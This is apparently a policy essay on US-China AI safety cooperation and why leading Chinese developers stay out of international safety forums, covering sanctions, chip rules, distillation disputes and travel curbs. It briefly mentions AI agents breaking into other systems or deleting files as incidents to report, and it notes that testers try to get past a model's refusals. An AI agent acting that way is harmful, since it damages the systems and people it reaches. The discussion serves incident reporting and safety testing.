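Trump has been open to safeguards but hostile to anything that might slow American companies. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said that "we have to be careful". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that, back in Washington, he suggested the two countries could set up safeguards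 together, then added, "Whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes this has very little reason to accept a slower pace unless he is sure the other side will slow down too.

Beijing hasn't publicly taken up the idea of a common pace either, but it may have moved closer to it at home. Delo reports that the government has sent officials from the internet regulator and the economic planning agency to Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. Such limits could be important because so many Chinese developers publish their weights. They would still differ from what Amodei asked for, since a company that delays a release can keep training more capable models in private. The discussions also may not lead to any limits.

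Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks the United States wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while it keeps its technological advantage. That seems right, and it explains why Washington could accept an incident channel fairly easily. Neither country would weaken its competitive position by warning the other about a runaway agent, but it might by accepting a shared limit on the pace of AI development. The country that is ahead would give up more under such a limit.

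### Can the channel grow?

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. Chan also thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

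Domestic politics support their view. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which leaves Trump less room to deliver on his promises, according to an analyst cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Democrats have also signalled that they will push for stricter chip controls. Much of the recent progress depends on Trump and Xi's publicly friendly relationship. According to CNA, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that no problem would arise while the two of them were running things, but Trump's term ends in January 2029.

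Others expect cooperation to grow slowly. Sisson didn't predict a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Experts interviewed for Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026) see room to cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, in spite of the mistrust. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to start talking regularly before the first real crisis.

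Events in the autumn of 2026 provide some evidence for this more hopeful view. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the head of Nvidia had just resigned in a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Either event could have given one side an excuse to drop AI from the agenda, but AI stayed on it. In November, Bessent also spoke about comparing test methods, which wasn't part of his September proposal. But two months after the agreement, the channel itself still didn't work.

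McGuire is probably right about limits on AI development, where each side would have to trust the other with something valuable. He is less convincing if his claim extends to the channel, because the missing parts require little trust. Each government can make its own companies detect and report incidents sooner, and would benefit even if the other never called. The first sign of the channel's growth would therefore be an American or Chinese rule requiring developers to tell their own government within a few days when one of their agents has entered someone else's system.

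## What keeps leading Chinese developers out

A Chinese incident-reporting rule would apply to every developer in the country, but most other channels are voluntary, and the leading Chinese companies rarely take part. The usual explanations are American sanctions, Chinese secrecy and the lack of invitations to Western forums. Each is partly right, but none accounts for all the companies.

### Who is missing

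The table covers eight Chinese developers and three efforts that companies or their staff could join. MiniMax is a start-up from Shanghai.

| Developer | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | IDAIS statements, 2023–25 | Singapore Consensus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | No | No |
| Alibaba | No | No | One employee |
| Moonshot | No | No | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Signed in 2024 | Chief executive and chief scientist signed | No |
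| ByteDance | No | Head of research signed | One employee |
| Tencent | No | None known | No |
| Huawei | No | None known | One employee |
| MiniMax | Signed by February 2025 | None known | No |

None of the eight is among the developers with an announced CAISI testing agreement.

None of the eight Chinese companies both signed the Seoul commitments and had an employee in the Singapore process. The two that signed are start-ups, and the three with someone on the Singapore list are large companies. Signing takes a start-up little effort and may impress customers abroad, while a large company can more easily spare a researcher to discuss a long document. But eight companies are too few to prove this explanation, and Tencent, which is as large as any of them, appears in none of the columns.

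DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent all signed the Chinese industry's safety pledge of December 2024, so the companies don't object to safety pledges in general. The question is why they avoid, or can't join, the efforts that involve foreigners.

### The Entity List

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu, and nine related companies to its Entity List. Anyone who wants to send them any goods, software or technical information subject to American export rules needs a licence, which the department will normally refuse. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the department accuses the companies of advancing China's military modernisation through AI research but gives no details.

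Z.ai (Zhipu AI) was the first Chinese developer of large language models on the US entity list, according to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*. The company replied that the decision had no factual basis and that it already had all the core technology it needed, Zhang (2025) reported in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*. MLex predicted that the listing would hurt international cooperation in *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025).

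The timing of Z.ai's addition to the Entity List seems to support that prediction, but other companies' records don't. Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments eight months before it was listed, and it missed the deadline for its safety framework, which fell within four weeks of the listing. MiniMax and 01.AI, which were not listed, missed the same deadline. Huawei, listed since 2019, had an employee contributing in Singapore alongside people from OpenAI and Anthropic, while DeepSeek and Moonshot, which Washington has threatened to list, had nobody there. The Entity List therefore can't be the main reason DeepSeek and Moonshot were absent.

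US threats to blacklist Chinese developers may still discourage them. In June 2026 a panel of several US departments approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face the Entity List or financial sanctions over distillation. On 23 November, four days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department moved to blacklist a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denies that the subsidiary ever diverted restricted chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* (The Business Times).

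A company can do little about such a listing by behaving well in a safety forum. The departments that decide can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove it. They judge whether the company threatens American national security or foreign policy, and publishing a safety framework doesn't obviously affect that judgment.

### What people may say at a meeting

American export rules cover technology as well as goods, and an engineer can "export" technology by explaining it to a foreigner. The rules still allow some useful conversation with Z.ai, because they exclude published information and generally exclude research whose results the scientists intend to publish and are free to share. This table is a rough guide for an American company, and lawyers would add exceptions.

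| Activity | With Moonshot, if it remains unlisted | With Z.ai, which is listed |
|---|---|---|
| Discuss published research | No licence | No licence |
| Write a joint paper that both will publish in full | Usually no licence | Usually no licence |
| Download and test the company's public weights | No licence | No licence |
| Send it ordinary unpublished testing software | Usually no licence | Licence, normally refused |
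| Send it the most advanced chips | Licence | Licence, normally refused |

Nearly everything in the Singapore Consensus falls under the first two rows. Financial sanctions would be a more serious obstacle, because they usually stop Americans from providing any services to the company.

Caution therefore probably prevents more meetings than the law does. After the United States listed Huawei in 2019, American companies withdrew from some discussions of technical standards because they weren't sure what they were allowed to say in front of its engineers. The Commerce Department had to exempt much of this work in 2020, and later extended the exemption to other listed organisations. It has no general exemption for AI safety. A company lawyer asked to approve a closed meeting with Z.ai can't know in advance what people will say there, and the company loses very little if the lawyer says no. The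 size of this effect is a guess, because nobody can count the meetings that companies decided not to hold.

### Chips and the value of secrecy

Chip controls don't regulate meetings either, but they give Chinese developers a reason to hide how they train their models.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and Chinese companies have responded by renting computing power abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. The rule the Commerce Department released on 16 November is meant to close this route.

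Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give companies headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or to several that share work. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100 performs just under 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000, and the limit equals roughly 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure. Companies train frontier models on far more chips than that. Data centres that already exceed the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get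 a licence.

This is a large legal change, because the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A Chinese company also can't avoid the chip rules by working through a foreign subsidiary, because the rules depend on where the parent company is headquartered, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

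Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chip rule could delay it until early 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad.

A developer in this position has good reasons to avoid questions about its training. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reported that in July the White House's science director, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used such systems in Thailand. In November Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on chips that American law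 bars from China. These claims may be wrong, but it is ordinary in a safety assessment to ask how much computing power a developer used and where, and the answer could become evidence in a sanctions case. Even a company that has broken no rules might prefer not to tell American officials which data centres it depends on.

Cooperation is possible despite chip controls. The controls were already in force when Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments. Xi called for coordination on AI safety three days after the November rule came out, though China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, as Global Times noted. Washington has also loosened the controls at times. In January 2026 it began judging licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*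 (2026).

Chip controls are hard to separate from the AI dialogue with Beijing. The Commerce Department says the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the new chip rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent also leads the dialogue. A Chinese company could reasonably wonder whether what it says about safety will be used in the next rule.

### Distillation and access to American models

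The argument over distillation has damaged trust between the companies more directly. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had linked more than 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot. Collins reports in *‘Extraction and distillation’* that in April the State Department asked its diplomats to raise the problem with other governments, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

The American government made its broadest accusation in September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and a smaller developer, StepFun. The agencies claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and that Beijing probably knew about it. The companies allegedly use resellers known as "transfer stations" to get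 around American developers' limits on where their models may be used.

China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The agencies agree that the technique can be legitimate, but they object to how the companies got access and how much they took. The ministry's defence of the technique doesn't address those objections.

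Safety testing a model can look very much like distilling it. Both involve sending the model thousands of hard questions, trying to get past its refusals and keeping the full answers, including any reasoning it shows. If Moonshot's staff tested Claude's safeguards in good faith, Anthropic would have trouble telling them from the users it wants to block. Chinese testers do examine American models, and Concordia AI monitors several. But joint testing would require an American developer to give a Chinese rival special access while trying to cut off the access that rival already has.

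Some Chinese developers are also under suspicion at home. China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' requests to Claude, according to a Gizmodo report cited by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). A company that both the US and Chinese governments are watching has very little reason to open its records to anybody.

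### Permission from Beijing

A Chinese researcher may also need official permission to attend a meeting abroad. In May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling. Previously, some engineers only had to report their plans. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that officials choose people based on their importance to the country as well as their rank.

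Beijing fears losing technology and the people who can build it. It had recently ordered Meta to give up its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, and it reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving the country. Bloomberg's sources said the travel limits weren't necessarily connected with the Manus case.

The limits became stricter in the autumn. Under State Council rules in force since 15 September, officials can stop people who endanger China's "industrial or technological security" from leaving. People who break the law abroad can lose the right to travel for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told AFP that such offences "can be vaguely defined", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Two weeks later Bloomberg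 reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval even for short trips.

These rules could affect what people say as well as whether they attend. An engineer who goes to Singapore and describes an unpublished test can't be sure whether an official will later call it a leak, and the engineer's family could lose their holidays too. However, most of the information about individual companies comes from unnamed sources, and needing approval is not the same as being banned. An Alibaba employee contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, although Alibaba was one of the companies in Bloomberg's first report.

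Data law adds to the uncertainty. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without approval, and officials must assess exports of "important data". A list of harmless test questions shouldn't cause trouble, but training records might, particularly if they went to a regulator such as the EU's AI Office. No Chinese developer is known to have refused a safety test for this reason, but a careful one would ask Chinese regulators for permission first, and they risk little by refusing it.

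The Chinese government can also make it easier for companies to take part. The pledge that attracted the large developers came from an alliance whose secretariat is a state think tank. Five Chinese companies had employees on the Singapore list in 2026, up from none in 2025, and people from several of CnAISDA's member organisations were already involved. The government may not have arranged this, but the companies would probably have stayed away if they had thought it disapproved.

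### What the companies would gain

Suppose both governments stopped getting in the way. It still isn't clear that DeepSeek or Moonshot would want to join.

CAISI mainly offers American developers classified expertise and a better relationship with their own government, and a Chinese developer would get neither. A foreign safety forum wouldn't help it satisfy China's internet regulator either, and CAISI will test the developer's published weights whether or not it cooperates.

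Chinese developers' reliance on open weights also makes testing before release less attractive. If testers find that a closed model helps people make weapons, the developer can add a filter on its own servers and release the model on time. A developer that publishes the weights can't rely on such a filter, so it may have to retrain the model or keep the weights private, and a competitor may publish a similar model in the meantime. Testing benefits the public more when the weights will be open, but a bad result also does more harm to the developer.

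The younger companies probably have small safety teams, but they publish too little for outsiders to confirm it. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026, perhaps because nobody had time or because they didn't want to. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 and its joint framework with Concordia AI suggest that team size needn't be decisive.

Access to foreign customers would be the most convincing reward. According to Singh's article, a source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers fear an American ban on their open-weight models. If taking part in safety work made a ban less likely, a Chinese company would have a strong commercial reason to join. The US government has not publicly offered anything like this.

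### Invitations, dates and subjects

The hosts left China out of some early meetings, and the New Delhi summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. But this explains why Chinese officials were absent better than why Chinese companies were, because the drafters of the Seoul commitments did approach some of the companies. Casper and Mindermann list who contributed in Singapore but not who was invited, so Moonshot may have declined an invitation or never received one. A meeting in the United States also requires a visa, which is one reason to hold talks elsewhere. Language is probably a minor problem for researchers, who often publish in English, and a bigger one for the executives and lawyers who must approve a text before the company signs it.

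Some Chinese observers see AI safety as a Western agenda, in which rich countries discuss distant catastrophes and refuse to discuss chips. Their complaint about chips is fair, because American officials kept export controls out of the September talks on AI, although the controls affect Chinese developers far more than any safety pledge does. The complaint about catastrophes is weaker, since Chinese scientists helped write the Beijing red lines and the Singapore Consensus, and Shanghai AI Lab tests models for several of the same dangers.

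### Should the forums try harder to include them?

People who want these companies to take part point first to their open-weight models. Only the developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, the safeguard Casper and Mindermann prefer. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai aren't persuaded to do so, a forum could recommend filtering every year with little effect on the models that most worry its members.

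Opponents answer that the same companies are already taking what they can. The American security agencies see another meeting as a chance for those companies to learn how American models work. The evidence for this fear is mixed. The agencies and Anthropic have published large numbers, but they are parties to the dispute, and Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. The accusations concern how companies obtained answers from commercial models, not anything they learned at a safety meeting. They are a good reason to withhold unpublished methods for drawing out a model's hacking ability, but little reason to avoid discussing a definition of an AI incident.

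The military objection is more serious. If Z.ai supports China's armed forces, a hacking test that an institute shares with the company could reach them. Outsiders can't judge the objection because the Commerce Department published one sentence of reasoning and no evidence. American developers also work for their own military, so a Chinese official could raise the same objection about them.

Another worry is that a company could gain respectability from a forum without changing what it does. Z.ai, whose promised safety framework is long overdue, is the obvious example. But Mistral and Inflection AI broke the same promise, and nobody proposes excluding them for being French or American. A forum can protect itself by giving companies credit only for what they deliver. METR's public list of frameworks already does this fairly well, and it causes the late companies some embarrassment.

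Critics also doubt that anyone could check what a Chinese company claims, and they are right about training data and about models the company uses only internally. But any institute can download and test a finished open-weight model, so claims about one can mostly be checked, and more easily than an American company's claims about a closed model.

Chinese officials also argue against taking part. The commerce ministry describes the distillation warnings as part of an American attempt to monopolise computing power and suppress competition, and in July it called American policy "AI hegemonism". On this view, a Chinese developer that helps American testers is helping people who want to put it out of business. CAISI has published mostly on Chinese models, which makes this view hard to dismiss completely.

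The case for including these companies is stronger for research on safeguards and for incident reports than for tests of hacking and weapons skills, where one leaked method could do real harm. The forums could include the companies in the research and reporting without including them in the tests.

### Four ways to make it easier

**Neutral hosts.** Singapore and other third countries let people meet without an American visa and without either government appearing to visit the other, but Chinese developers still need Beijing's permission to travel. Holding every second meeting in Shanghai or meeting by video would remove that need, though neither would protect an engineer from trouble over what they said. Singapore's position has also become more awkward because it is one of five countries that Washington's new chip rule treats as having a higher risk of diversion, and Alibaba's newly listed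 subsidiary is there.

Each side could run the same test on its own computers, so that no company has to hand over private weights or send staff abroad. If the organisers publish the test software first, they also avoid most of the licensing problem, even with Z.ai. When a model's weights are open, both sides can easily confirm that they have the same model by comparing hashes of the model file, which are short codes that change if anyone alters the file. They could then exchange hashes of their results before sharing the results, so that neither could secretly adjust its scores to match the other's. This would work well for tests of reliability or ordinary refusals, but not for tests of the most dangerous skills, which the institutes don't want to publish.

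Companies could share incident reports before they give foreign testers access to their models. A company can report that an agent deleted files or entered the wrong network without revealing how it trained the model. This avoids the arguments over chips, weights and distillation, and a company that would never accept a foreign tester might agree to it. But companies will report very little if they expect the reports to be used in a sanctions case or a criminal investigation at home. Each government would have to promise not to use them that way, and that promise would probably matter more than the design of the reporting form.

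The Commerce Department could exempt safety work from licensing, as it already does for technical standards, by listing activities that need no licence, such as sharing test software, reporting incidents and explaining how to filter training data. The exemption could leave out private model weights and methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. It would remove much of the uncertainty about meeting with Z.ai, Huawei or BAAI, the Beijing research centre. It should also be easier than taking any of them off the Entity List, which requires every department to agree. DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list, so the exemption would help them only if Washington added them. It also wouldn't settle the distillation dispute. Beijing could similarly approve travel to named safety meetings in advance.

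Separate tests look like the best place to start, because two laboratories could begin them without a new law or a summit. The exemption would become more urgent if Washington carried out its threats against DeepSeek and Moonshot. In the meantime, the organisers in Singapore could publish the names of the companies they invite. This would take almost no effort, and people could see whether DeepSeek declined an invitation or never received one.
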